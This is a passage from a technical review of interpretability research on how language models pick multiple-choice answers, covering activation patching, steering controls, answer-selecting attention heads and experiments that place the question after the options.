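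Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole activation clashes with its surroundings because it describes one option but comes after another. This can't be the full explanation, because matching by label also puts an activation after the wrong content when the labels move, and the whole activation had a faithfulness of 0.94 in that case.

If patching along a direction changes the output more than patching the whole activation does, that is not extra evidence that the direction is the right one. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two dimensions. The activation changes by (1, 0) between two runs, and the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either entry. Patching the whole activation therefore changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because this also moves the second entry, which did not differ between the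 runs.

Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect tend to find directions with a larger effect than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions this way in 14 models, at the last state before the output. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of patching the whole state. When they instead trained the directions to match the whole state's effect, the excess nearly disappeared. Wong and colleagues' probe learned only to predict which options are correct, so its training did not favour a large effect. Results from a direction trained to change the answer need more caution, and it is useful to compare them with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place.

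Patching along a direction can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. In the tiny network from the start of this section, the output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero on real inputs. Suppose we patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The internal state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied x. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in h₁ between the two runs to make h₂ nonzero.

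Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model must choose between two names. Patching one direction inside an MLP layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching all the activations inside that layer slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion. Patching a direction they had trained the same way there removed 140.7% of the preference, while patching the whole stream removed 123.6%. The direction still had a large effect after they removed the part that doesn't affect the attention heads that read this signal.

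Another check is to freeze the attention weights after the edited position at their values from the unpatched run. If later heads use the correctness score to decide where to attend, freezing them should remove most of the edit's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that trained directions can also raise attention to positions the model would normally ignore, so the result needs to be compared with the result of patching the whole activation.

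### Controls for patching and steering

Steering adds αw to an activation, where α is a strength the researcher chooses. It doesn't require a clean run, so nothing keeps the edited activation within its normal range. A large enough push in almost any direction will change some answers, so steering needs more controls than patching.

To compare w with random directions, the researcher adds random vectors of the same length as αw at the same positions. The lengths must match because simply copying the projection onto a random direction would be a far smaller edit than copying the correctness score. In a model with 3,072 entries per activation, such as Llama-3.2-3B, the difference between two activations has a projection onto a typical random direction of only about 2% of its length. If w has a larger effect than all of ten random vectors, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, and reaching 0.05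 takes at least 19 vectors. A more demanding comparison uses directions refitted to shuffled correctness labels, because activations vary more along these than along random vectors.

The experiment should test several values of α, the strength of the edit. A natural unit for α is the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect options at that layer. The effect should grow from zero as α increases and reverse when α is negative. An effect that appears only at several times that gap may come from disrupting the model.

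Adding the same vector while the model continues unrelated text shows whether the vector damages the model in general. The experiment should also target each option in turn, because a steering vector that always makes the model answer "A" will seem to work whenever option A is the target.

Wong and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions. Matching by content cannot replace this comparison because it may hardly change the activation. Changing one coordinate has a large effect in Llama, which is unlikely to come from a random disturbance, but a comparison with random vectors of equal length would be an easy way to settle the question.

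*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) has a design worth copying. It patches activations in three models on 512 ARC-Challenge questions, at layers chosen using 128 separate questions from another benchmark. It patches in both directions between two versions of each prompt and repeats the test with the option labels in different orders. One control makes random changes of equal length. The other replaces an activation with itself, which should have no effect, so any change would reveal a bug.

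### Directions that predict errors but don't correct them

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* looks at medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right when it answers several times, but sometimes gets wrong after long written reasoning. A probe distinguished these wrong responses from correct ones about 81% of the time. The study also tested whether adding fixed vectors to the model's activations would correct the errors, using strengths from 0.5 to 3 on 1,273 test questions. At a strength of 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation.

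Steering with the vectors affected the model's answers. In three conditions that the study examined closely, 38% to 56% of answers changed, and the answers shifted towards one letter. Some answers would have changed without steering, because the model sampled its responses with some randomness, and unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. The changes did not reliably improve accuracy, and steering along the direction shared by several kinds of error lowered it by 12.1 percentage points.

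The refusal experiment was a weak positive control. Steering raised refusals from 4 to at most 9 out of 50 borderline requests, and that maximum came at a strength of 6, twice the highest strength used on the medical questions. The experiment shows that the code worked, but not that the strengths used on the medical questions were well chosen.

On 300 questions, erasing the error-related direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Erasing each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average, and the worst of the ten lowered it by 2.0, so the 3.9-point loss was specific to the error-related direction. A small neural network that computed a different edit for each activation did raise accuracy, by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong.

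Nwadike and colleagues got similar results with their small arithmetic model, even when they optimised a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely. Steering the attention heads where correct and incorrect cases were furthest apart worked no better than steering random heads. Reversing the direction did not consistently reverse the effect, and steering at every step mostly made more answers wrong. The vectors did change how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked. They compared steering strengths on only 16 problems per setting, so they may have missed a better strength.

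A single direction can also be too coarse. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined 42 questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B answered incorrectly with "yes" or "no". Adding an average difference between activations corrected 8 of them, far fewer than copying whole activations corrected. Swapping a single number that a probe could read had no detectable effect.

These failures are weak evidence about whether a model uses its option scores, since correcting an answer is harder than changing one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports that steering before the written reasoning can change answers. A fixed vector is also poorly suited to correcting multiple-choice answers, because adding αw at all four newlines raises every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Raising only the correct option's score could fix the answer, but the researcher would already need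 to know which option is correct.

A fairer test of correction would widen the gaps between the scores that the model already has. With s̄ as the average score of a question's options, the edit to option k would be

hₖ + γ (sₖ − s̄) w

where γ is a positive number. This raises the options that already score above average and lowers the rest, without using the answer key. It requires a first run to collect all four scores, because the early newlines come before the later options. The edit could improve accuracy on questions where the highest-scoring option is correct but the model chooses another letter, so a researcher should first count how many such questions there are.

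## Tracing how the answer step uses the score

In the example prompt, option C gets its correctness score at position 30, but the model predicts the answer letter at position 38. Editing the scores at the newlines can change that letter, and only attention heads can carry the effect from one position to the other. Finding those heads and showing that they respond to the correctness direction would be better evidence than the edits alone that the model uses the direction.

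The heads could do this in one step or two. In the one-step route, the newline at position 30 already contains the letter "C", and a head at position 38 copies it from there. In the two-step route, a head at position 38 copies only the winning option's place in the list, which is third here. A later head then attends to the third label, at position 26, and copies its letter.

### Correct letter heads in Chinchilla

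Lieberum and colleagues found something close to the two-step route in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the logit of the correct letter at the last token. On six MMLU topics, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying in these components' outputs from a prompt with a different correct letter recovered most of the model's accuracy at giving that other letter.

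Some of the 32 heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the label of the correct option and copy its letter. The causal mask prevents a label from attending to its option's text, which comes after it, so the information that an option is correct must come from somewhere other than the label.

To find out where, the researchers split each query and key into its average over many prompts and a remainder, q = q̄ + δq and k = k̄ + δk. The dot product then has four terms:

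q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

The first two terms are the same at every label, so they can't favour one. Only δq · δk distinguished the correct label from the others. If the labels contained a mark of correctness and the heads always responded to it, q̄ · δk would have been larger at the correct label. These heads therefore attend to a label based on a query that changes with the question, rather than reading a correctness score at the labels.

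Three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce this behaviour, and the keys of the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron. Any four points fit in three dimensions, so this is not very surprising. If these dimensions stored only an option's place in the list, the heads should work equally well with any labels. But with random capital letters, the three dimensions restored only a third to a half of the performance that could be recovered, so they seem to represent partly the place and partly the familiar letters A to D.

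Other heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, carry the information about the winning option to the query. They attend from the last token to the final tokens of the correct option's text. The most important, head 18 of layer 24, had little direct effect on the letter but a very large total effect, because its output changes where the correct letter heads attend. Ranking heads by direct effect understates the importance of such a head. The comparison of heads across prompt orders in *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* has the same limitation.

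If Chinchilla uses a correctness score, it probably does so in the content gatherers. Lieberum and colleagues did not establish how these heads find the right option. They speculate that the query is a compressed version of the question and matches the text that answers it. If so, the model would not need to store a score at each option, because the head would evaluate the options by comparing the query with the keys.

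### When the choice reaches the last token

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layer at which the model's choice reaches the last token. They tested each of three open models on colour-copying questions, HellaSwag and MMLU. They made versions of each question with the correct option in different positions, then copied the residual stream at the last token from one version to another, one layer at a time.

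In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the stream from layer 24 changed the answer to the colour questions, but copying it from earlier layers did not. A single attention head in layer 24 caused this change. Layer 24 was also the most important layer on HellaSwag, even though the model is much less accurate on that benchmark. The model thus seems to use the same route for easy and hard questions.

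Wiegreffe and colleagues also multiplied the stream at each layer by the model's output matrix to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The correct letter gained most at layers 26 and 29, later than the layer that determined the choice. So for a few layers, the stream contained enough information to determine the letter, but not yet in the form that the output matrix uses.

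Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that Olmo's layer 24 encodes the winning option's position and layer 29 encodes the label at that position. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate layers gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched abruptly to the right labels at layer 29. Copying the stream between a prompt with letters and one with numbers, with the correct option in the same position, also showed that layer 29 was the important one.

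*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this idea by changing both the correct option's place and the labels. Suppose one prompt has the labels A to D, and the other has Q, Z, R and X, with the correct option second. The researcher copies part of the activation from the second prompt into the first. The model should then answer "B", the second label in its own prompt, if that part stores the place, or "Z" if it stores the label. Trained subspaces separated place from label in many layers. Results from subspaces trained for their effect on the output should be read with some caution, but copying whole activations also located the place in some layers.

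Models have to learn this step. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved versions of the Olmo 7B base model and found that its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Fitting a correctness direction to the earlier versions would show whether a model can score options before it can turn the scores into letters.

### The World War II question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

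Kamath and colleagues traced the choice in more detail on their World War II question. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the prompt ended with "Answer: (". An earlier analysis had shown that the "B" label influenced the answer "B", but it could not explain why the model attended to that label rather than "A" or "C", because it treated the attention weights as fixed.

To explain the weights, Kamath and colleagues used a sparse dictionary to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error:

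h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. An attention score, which is the dot product of a query and a key before the softmax, is linear in the stream at each of the two positions. Substituting the sum at both positions and multiplying out gives one term for every pair of components, one from the query side and one from the key side. A pair of features contributes

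fᵢ f′ⱼ (Qdᵢ) · (Kd′ⱼ)

where the primes mark the key side. The terms add up to the attention score, so sorting them by size shows which pairs matter most. The table works through a simplified case with invented numbers.

| Query side | Key side | At 1776 | At 1945 | At 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Correct answer | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Multiple-choice answer needed | Correct answer | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
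| Multiple-choice answer needed | A year | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attention score | | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.6 |

If the head attends only to the three options, the softmax turns these scores into a weight of 97% on 1945. The "year" term adds the same amount to all three scores, so it doesn't affect the choice between the options.

The real analysis found a small set of heads that carry information from option B to the end of the prompt. Two terms in the table resemble the ones that made these heads attend to option B. One paired the correct-answer feature with the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers regardless of context. The other paired the correct-answer feature with query features that are active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthened the tendency.

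The researchers then edited the correct-answer features on the key side. In one experiment they reduced the features on option B, and in two others they also added them to option A or option C. They tracked the model's answer as they increased the strength of the edits, and they report that these experiments validated the mechanism. However, each edit covered every token from the start of an option's text to the start of the next option's text, including the newline and the next option's label, so the experiments do not show which of these tokens the heads rely on.

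The analysis also did not explain where the correct-answer feature comes from. It seemed to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for "end of World War 2" on the question, but the path from the question to the option ran through the error terms, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to capture. The method also explains only one attention score at a time. Because the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all positions, a full explanation has to cover the scores of the other options too.

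### What determines where the heads attend

Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a single direction can control the choice. They studied what they call decision heads, such as head 24 of layer 17 in Llama 3. They approximated the attention score between the last token and an option's token j as a product of three numbers:

attention score ≈ (u_q · h_last) × c × (u_k · hⱼ)

The directions u_q and u_k and the constant c are the same for every prompt. The first factor was consistently positive and is the same for every option in a question, so the option with the largest projection onto u_k gets the most attention, just as the option with the largest projection onto w gets the highest correctness score.

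To test this, they edited only the keys that the decision heads use at the last token. They removed the existing component along the feature and added a multiple of the feature at the last token of one option. In all four model families, this made the model choose that option more often, whichever option it was. Random orthogonal vectors had a negligible effect, and so did the same edit to the values. Because the edit changed only the keys, it must have acted through the heads' attention, whereas an edit to the whole residual stream could also act through other paths.

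The heads mostly copy information from the options' tokens. Sun and colleagues took prompts in which a persuasive passage had made Llama switch to a wrong answer, and restored only the head's attention weights from a run without the passage. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 when they restored the head's whole output. The tokens already contained a code for which option they belonged to, and the head copied it almost unchanged. This mechanism resembles the one-step route more than Chinchilla's.

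The direction u_k ranks options by how likely the heads are to select them, not by whether they are correct, although the two usually agree. For example, the persuasive passage came before the options and changed their projections onto u_k, so the heads attended to the wrong option.

When Goel and colleagues put a harmful statement before the question they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, the correct-answer feature usually remained stronger on the true option, but the heads often attended to the false one. The pair of features that normally draws attention to the correct answer was still active, but a second pair, made up of a refusal feature on the query side and harm-detection features on the key side, opposed it. The second pair's effect on attention was strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs, and could outweigh the first pair's effect.

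Turning down the refusal feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. The edit had the same effect when the researchers applied it only to the query side of some middle-layer heads. So a model can give the true option the highest correctness score and still answer with another letter, because correctness is only one contribution to the attention score. Sun and colleagues fitted u_k to whole attention scores, so u_k would tend to absorb these competing contributions, unlike a feature for correctness.

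Calculating the cosine similarity between u_k and a probe's w from the same layer of the same model would compare them directly. Repeating the key-only edit with w in place of u_k would test whether the heads respond to the correctness direction itself. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to split attention scores into a few interpretable parts, which could help in models that have no feature dictionary.

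### Checking an answer without computing it

The model might score each option by working out the answer from the question and comparing the option with it. Kamath and colleagues expected something similar when they asked Haiku to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", but they found no clear evidence that the model first derived "yellow" and then compared it with the color in the prompt.

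Instead, they found attention heads that respond to whether the two words fit together. The query comes from the colour and the key from "banana". In what they call concordance heads, the attention score rises when "banana" is paired with "yellow" and falls when it is paired with "red". Discordance heads show the reverse. When a concordance head attends to "banana", its output activates a feature for plausible properties, which in turn activates a correct-answer feature. The output of a discordance head leads to features for false statements.

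The researchers tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads, leaving the prompt unchanged. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling a single head's output was enough to flip the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger edit than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several checks may have to succeed before the model treats an answer as correct, while one clear mismatch can rule it out.

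The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The query at "23" contained a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which matched the 5 in the first equation and clashed with the 6 in the second. Again, there was no clear sign that the model calculated the sum first.

Heads of this kind would explain how an option can get a score before the model has processed the options after it. At "carbon dioxide", a head could compare that option with the features for gases that plants take in. The score would then measure how well the option fits the question. If two options both fit well, the heads at the end of the prompt would have to select one. But Kamath and colleagues studied these heads only in yes-no questions, so the link to option scores is a hypothesis. It could be tested by reducing the heads' attention from an option to the question and checking whether that option's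 correctness score falls.

### Reading the answer from queries and keys

If certain heads select the answer, we can read it from their queries and keys without training a probe. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, score each option by the dot product of the query at the last token and the key at the newline after the option. In the example prompt, the score of option C in a given head is q₃₈ · k₃₀. The predicted answer is the option with the highest score.

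This score is closely related to a correctness score. Writing out the query and the key gives

q₃₈ · k₃₀ = (Qh₃₈) · (Kh₃₀) = (KᵀQh₃₈) · h₃₀

so the query-key score is the projection of the newline activation onto the vector KᵀQh₃₈. A correctness direction is fixed, whereas this vector depends on the prompt. If it points in nearly the same direction for every question, the head is reading a score that the model stored at the newline. If it changes a great deal with the question, the head may be doing the matching itself, as Lieberum and colleagues speculated about the content gatherers. The cosine similarity of the vectors from different questions would show which is closer to the truth. The approximation by Sun and colleagues suggests that a good deal of it is fixed, at least in the decision heads.

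Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the best head for each benchmark using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the model's top choice of letter and then for the head's score. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue is the dialogue part of HaluEval.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.3 → 74.5 | 59.1 → 62.5 | 72.9 → 75.9 |
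| CosmosQA | 82.0 → 87.6 | 80.7 → 84.2 | 88.9 → 91.3 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 → 82.1 | 39.2 → 64.0 | 69.5 → 85.2 |
| HaluDialogue | 44.3 → 67.8 | 51.5 → 56.1 | 18.9 → 68.7 |

Some of these gains are very large, which suggests that the middle layers often contain information about the right option that doesn't reach the answer. But the prompts made it hard for the models to give a letter, because they contained no instructions or worked examples and every question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. The 18.9% on HaluDialogue is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four real options, so the model may often have picked an extra one. Adding worked examples narrowed the gap on MMLU and CosmosQA. The head also had an advantage because the researchers used labelled questions to choose it.

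In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads outperform the model's own letter choice on all four benchmarks: head 19 of layer 16, heads 26 and 29 of layer 17, and head 9 of layer 18. Sun and colleagues found the largest causal effect in head 24 of layer 17, which is not among these four. The two results are closer than they appear, because heads 24 and 26 belong to the same group of four heads, which share one key matrix. The two heads therefore compute identical keys and differ in their queries.

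When Tulchinskii and colleagues zeroed every head whose query-key score did better than guessing, the model's accuracy fell to nearly chance, so these heads do affect its answers. However, the query-key score leaves out a step that the heads use. Llama rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions, which makes attention sensitive to distance. Without this rotation, the option with the highest score is not always the one the head attends to most.

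Attention weights can also show how decisive a choice is. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) measured the gap in attention between the two option labels that received the most attention in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. It found four heads with consistently large gaps. The attention in these heads varied with the set of labels used for the options.

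### When the winning option becomes readable

The studies so far concentrate on the last token. Wong and colleagues asked whether the model has already chosen an option before that token. They trained a linear classifier on the residual stream at single positions after the list of options. In the example prompt, these are the newline at position 35 and the three tokens of "Answer: (". The classifier has four outputs, one for each option, and predicts which option has won (the winner identity). Its training labels were the correct options in ARC-Easy.

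In both Llama and Qwen, the winner was readable with high accuracy in the middle layers at the newline after the last option, but accuracy there fell in later layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", accuracy stayed low until the late layers and then rose sharply. Wong and colleagues suggest that attention moves the information to the end of the prompt, after which it no longer has to be readable at the newline.

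In the training prompts, the third option always had the label C, so a classifier that predicts "C" could be reading either the place or the letter. To separate them, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels in new prompts, kept the texts in order and did not retrain the classifier. With shuffled labels the example could look like this:

| Place | Option | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B) oxygen | |
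| 2 | (D) carbon monoxide | |
| 3 | (A) carbon dioxide | Yes |
| 4 | (C) nitrogen | |

A classifier that relies on an option's place in the list should still predict "C" for the third option, while one that relies on its letter should predict "A". At the newline after the list, the classifiers predicted the place well in the middle layers but failed to predict the letter in any layer. Near the end of the prompt the pattern reversed, and in late layers they predicted the letter almost perfectly. Based on this evidence, Wong and colleagues propose that the model first selects a winning option and later binds it to a letter.

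The order of the two signals fits the findings on Olmo and Chinchilla well, but the fact that classifiers can read the winner at position 35 is weaker evidence of an early decision than it appears. The plots of label activations showed that models keep some record of whether the previous option was correct. If the newline at position 30 already indicates that the third option is a good answer, position 35 could contain a copy of this record, even if the model hasn't compared all four options there. Wong and colleagues applied their classifiers only after the complete list. Testing the same classifiers at position 30 would show how much changes once the model has read option D.

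### Why editing the winner works only at the end

Wong and colleagues next tested whether the winner signal affects the answer. The classifier has a weight vector for each option, and together the four vectors span a small subspace. They replaced the part of the activation in that subspace with its value from a clean run:

h_patched = h_corrupt + P(h_clean − h_corrupt)

The matrix P projects onto the subspace, so the edit leaves everything outside it unchanged. The edit is the four-way version of copying a single correctness score.

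The edit had almost no effect on the letter when made at the newline after the list or at the word "Answer". The effect increased at the colon and rose sharply at the final bracket, where faithfulness exceeded 1, meaning the edit raised the clean letter's logit above its value in the clean run. The weak effect at the newline looks inconsistent with the one-coordinate newline edits, whose faithfulness reached 0.87 in Llama.

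| Signal | Position in the example | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness score of each option | 18, 24, 30 and 35 | Large in Llama, about half as large in Qwen |
| Place of the winning option | 35 | Negligible |
| Letter of the winning option | 38 | Large |

The heads found by Sun and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues may explain this, because they attend from the end of the prompt directly to the individual options. Editing the score at position 30 changes how much attention option C gets, which changes the answer letter. Editing the winner signal at position 35 leaves the scores at positions 18, 24 and 30 unchanged, so the heads can still select the same option. The winner signal may be a by-product of reading the list, or a redundant copy.

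Evidence from Bick and colleagues' cut-down Llama supports the direct route, because the model remained accurate when the head at the last token could attend only to the newlines that end the options. This evidence is not decisive, because position 35 was one of those newlines.

The null result at position 35 is informative mainly when the contents move. In that condition, the winner's place changes from second to third, so copying the winner signal should push the model towards the clean answer if the model relies on that signal. When only the labels move, carbon dioxide is third in both the clean and the counterfactual prompt. If the winner signal stores the place, its value is nearly the same in both prompts, and copying it changes almost nothing even if the model relies on it.

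Wong and colleagues warn against reading too much into differences between their two kinds of edit, since one changes a single dimension and the other several. The number of dimensions can't easily explain this result, because the edit that changed more of them had less effect. The number of positions edited might matter more. The score edits changed the activations at two newlines, raising one option's score and lowering another's, while the winner edit changed one position.

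A cleaner test would separate the two roles of position 35. A researcher could add a neutral line after the list, such as "End of options", fit the winner classifier at the end of that line, and then block attention from the answer prompt to different positions. If the model answers directly from the option scores, blocking the four option newlines should bring accuracy close to guessing, and blocking the added line should lower it only slightly. If the model first computes a winner and answers from that, blocking the added line should lower accuracy more.

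## Testing prompts where the question comes after the options

Most experiments on correctness directions put the question before the options. In an options-first version of the example prompt, the model reads the four gases, then "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?", then "Answer: (". A capable model can still answer, even though it processed "carbon dioxide" before reading the question. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from cases like this that correctness scores at the ends of options can't be the main way language models answer multiple-choice questions.

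### What an option's activation can contain

Because of the causal mask, the activation at the end of "carbon dioxide" can't depend on a question that comes after it. If the question changes to "Which gas makes up most of the air?", that activation stays the same, even though the answer is now nitrogen. A direction can therefore separate correct from incorrect options there only to the extent that the options alone indicate which is correct. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) expresses the same constraint as zero mutual information between the options' activations and any later text, given the text up to the end of the options.

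The LessWrong post mentions that details can also come too late, such as in a remark after the options that begins "Oh and by the way". Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take in?" and a note after the options adds that the plants are in the dark. The note changes the answer from carbon dioxide to oxygen, but it can't change the scores at the ends of the options.

The post's other case is a question about which of two hands would win a game of rock-paper-scissors. If the first option is "rock", it is correct when the second is "scissors" and incorrect when the second is "paper". At the end of "rock", the model hasn't processed the second option yet, so no score there can be right in both cases. Ordinary comparisons such as "Which of these animals is heaviest?" don't have this problem, because each animal's weight would work as its score.

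Option scores could still produce the right answer to the rock-paper-scissors question. If the first option always scores 0.5 and the second scores 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, the winner always has the higher score. This fails for some longer lists. For example, if the question is "Which is the odd one out?", the answer is "cat" for the list "cat, hammer, saw, drill" and "hammer" for the list "cat, hammer, dog, horse". The scores of "cat" and "hammer" are the same in both lists, so the model needs some other mechanism to get both answers right.

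### How much accuracy models lose

If models depend on scores at the ends of options, they should do worse when the question comes last. The LessWrong post reports that its Llama 3 models usually did only slightly worse, and treats this as evidence against the idea. But some of the drops were large. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered 98.6% of ARC-Easy questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first, so its error rate rose nearly sixfold. On single-digit addition, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 44.4%. The 8-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 91.6% to 55.2%.

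Ok and Lee measured how much worse 21 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, did on four reading tests when the passage came after the question and options instead of before them. With the passage last, the models did about as well as with no passage at all.

| Place of the passage | Intervention | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 69.3% |
| First | Block attention from the options to the passage | 42.5% |
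| Last | None | 54.5% |
| Last | Copy in the options' activations from the passage-first prompt | 60.5% |
| Last | Repeat the options after the passage | 62.8% |

Five worked examples raised accuracy with the passage last by only 3.1 points, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap. The models could repeat the options word for word about 94% of the time in both orders, so failure to recall them doesn't explain the gap either. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that can attend to later tokens within a block of text, had almost no gap.

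Copying in the options' activations closed 40% of the gap, which is good evidence that models use information they compute at the options. That information need not be a correctness score, because the copied activations include everything the option tokens picked up from the passage. Copying only the component along w would test whether models use the score. The blocking experiment is harder to interpret, because accuracy is 12 points higher in the ordinary passage-last prompt than with the block, even though the options can't attend to the passage in either case. So the block must have disrupted the models in some other way too.

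### Nearly the same heads in both orders

The model is less accurate when the question comes after the options, so reading the question first helps. But it still gets 91.8% with the question last, so it must have another way to choose. The LessWrong post compared the attention heads involved in each order to find out whether the model uses the same method in both.

The comparison needed models that do well in both orders. The post tested Llama 3 models on four kinds of question: ARC-Easy, addition, matching a definition to a word, and finding a given word among the options. It then chose three pairs of model and topic with at least 90% accuracy in both orders:

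- Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on ARC-Easy
- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on definitions
- Llama-3.2-3B on finding a given word

For each pair and each order, the post ranked the heads by their direct effect on the prediction of the correct answer. It kept the top heads that together accounted for 80% of the effect. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, and their top heads had the same ranks. Option scores can't work when the options come first, so the post infers that some other mechanism is mainly responsible for predicting the correct answer in both orders.

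The post acknowledges that this inference has limits. The argument from the causal mask does not rule out models using a correctness score when one is available, perhaps to reinforce another mechanism. The experiment covers only the Llama 3 family, and a list of heads only partly describes how a model answers. A mechanism based on correctness scores might act through indirect effects, or through the same heads as the options-first mechanism.

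Indirect effects are a serious concern because, if Llama has correct letter heads like Chinchilla's, the lists for the two orders would look alike no matter how the model found the option.

The choice of pairs also favours the post's conclusion, because requiring 90% accuracy in both orders selects the cases in which the model has a good method that doesn't need option scores. Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, which lost 36 points, would be more revealing, although its errors would make the comparison of heads messier. Finding a given word among the options is also an unusual task, because the model can solve it by matching words without evaluating anything.

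### Filter heads

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that works when the question comes last. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", followed by an instruction to find the fruit. In the middle layers, they found 79 attention heads, which they call filter heads, that attend from the end of the prompt to the item that fits. The query contains the criterion (being a fruit), and the keys contain information about what each item is. The model tests the items only once it has the criterion, which programmers call lazy evaluation.

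To test this, the researchers copied the heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt that had a different list and asked for something else, such as a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model favoured the fruit in the new list. The figure was still 80% when the first list contained no fruit, so the queries must contain the criterion and not just the answer. When the researchers also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases.

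These heads are also necessary for the task. On prompts that the model normally answers correctly, disabling them lowered accuracy to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% after disabling the same number of random heads. In a version of the task where the model answers with the letter of an option, disabling the 45 filter heads for that version lowered accuracy to 0.4%. That is far below what guessing would give, so disabling them probably interfered with more than the choice of option.

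Filter heads can't account for every question a model answers when the options come first. Copying their queries almost never worked when the criterion was a rhyme, and disabling the heads did little harm when the model had to count the matching items.

### Match flags when the question comes first

When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question before the list, the models were just as accurate, but copying queries mostly stopped working. In Gemma-2-27B, copying succeeded in 82% of cases when both prompts had the question last and in 5.5% when both had it first.

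Their explanation is that the model can now test each item as it reads it, which programmers call eager evaluation. It stores the result in the item's activations as a match flag, a signal that the item fits the question. At the end of the prompt, the model only has to find the flagged item, so the criterion in the query matters much less. A match flag is close to what this report calls a correctness score, although it might be spread over many directions.

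In the first test, the researchers erased the flags by replacing each list item's activations at every layer with those for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last. The replacement also removes other information, such as the item's place in the list, but the high accuracy with the question last suggests that this loss does little harm.

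An accuracy of 46% is still well above guessing, so the model has some way to answer without the flags. The filter heads may account for part of this accuracy. If the replacement left out the commas after the items, the model may also have rebuilt some flags there, since a comma can attend to both the question and the item before it.

In the second test, the researchers moved the flag to a wrong item. Suppose the list is "peach, scooter, watch, pen" and the question asks for the fruit. The researchers replaced every item's activations with those from prompts that had the same list but a different question. They chose these prompts so that only one item, say "watch", came from a prompt in which it was the answer. They also replaced the activations at the last two tokens, one layer at a time, with those from a prompt that asked for something else, such as the vehicle. When they did this in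 the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose "watch", which answered neither question.

When the question came last, replacing the items' activations made almost no difference. Sen Sharma and colleagues treat this as support for their account, but the result may have been unavoidable. If the replacement activations also came from prompts with the question last, the causal mask would have made them identical to the originals. The experiment would then show that there is no flag to move in this order, but not whether the model would use a flag if it had one.

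### Whether the two studies conflict

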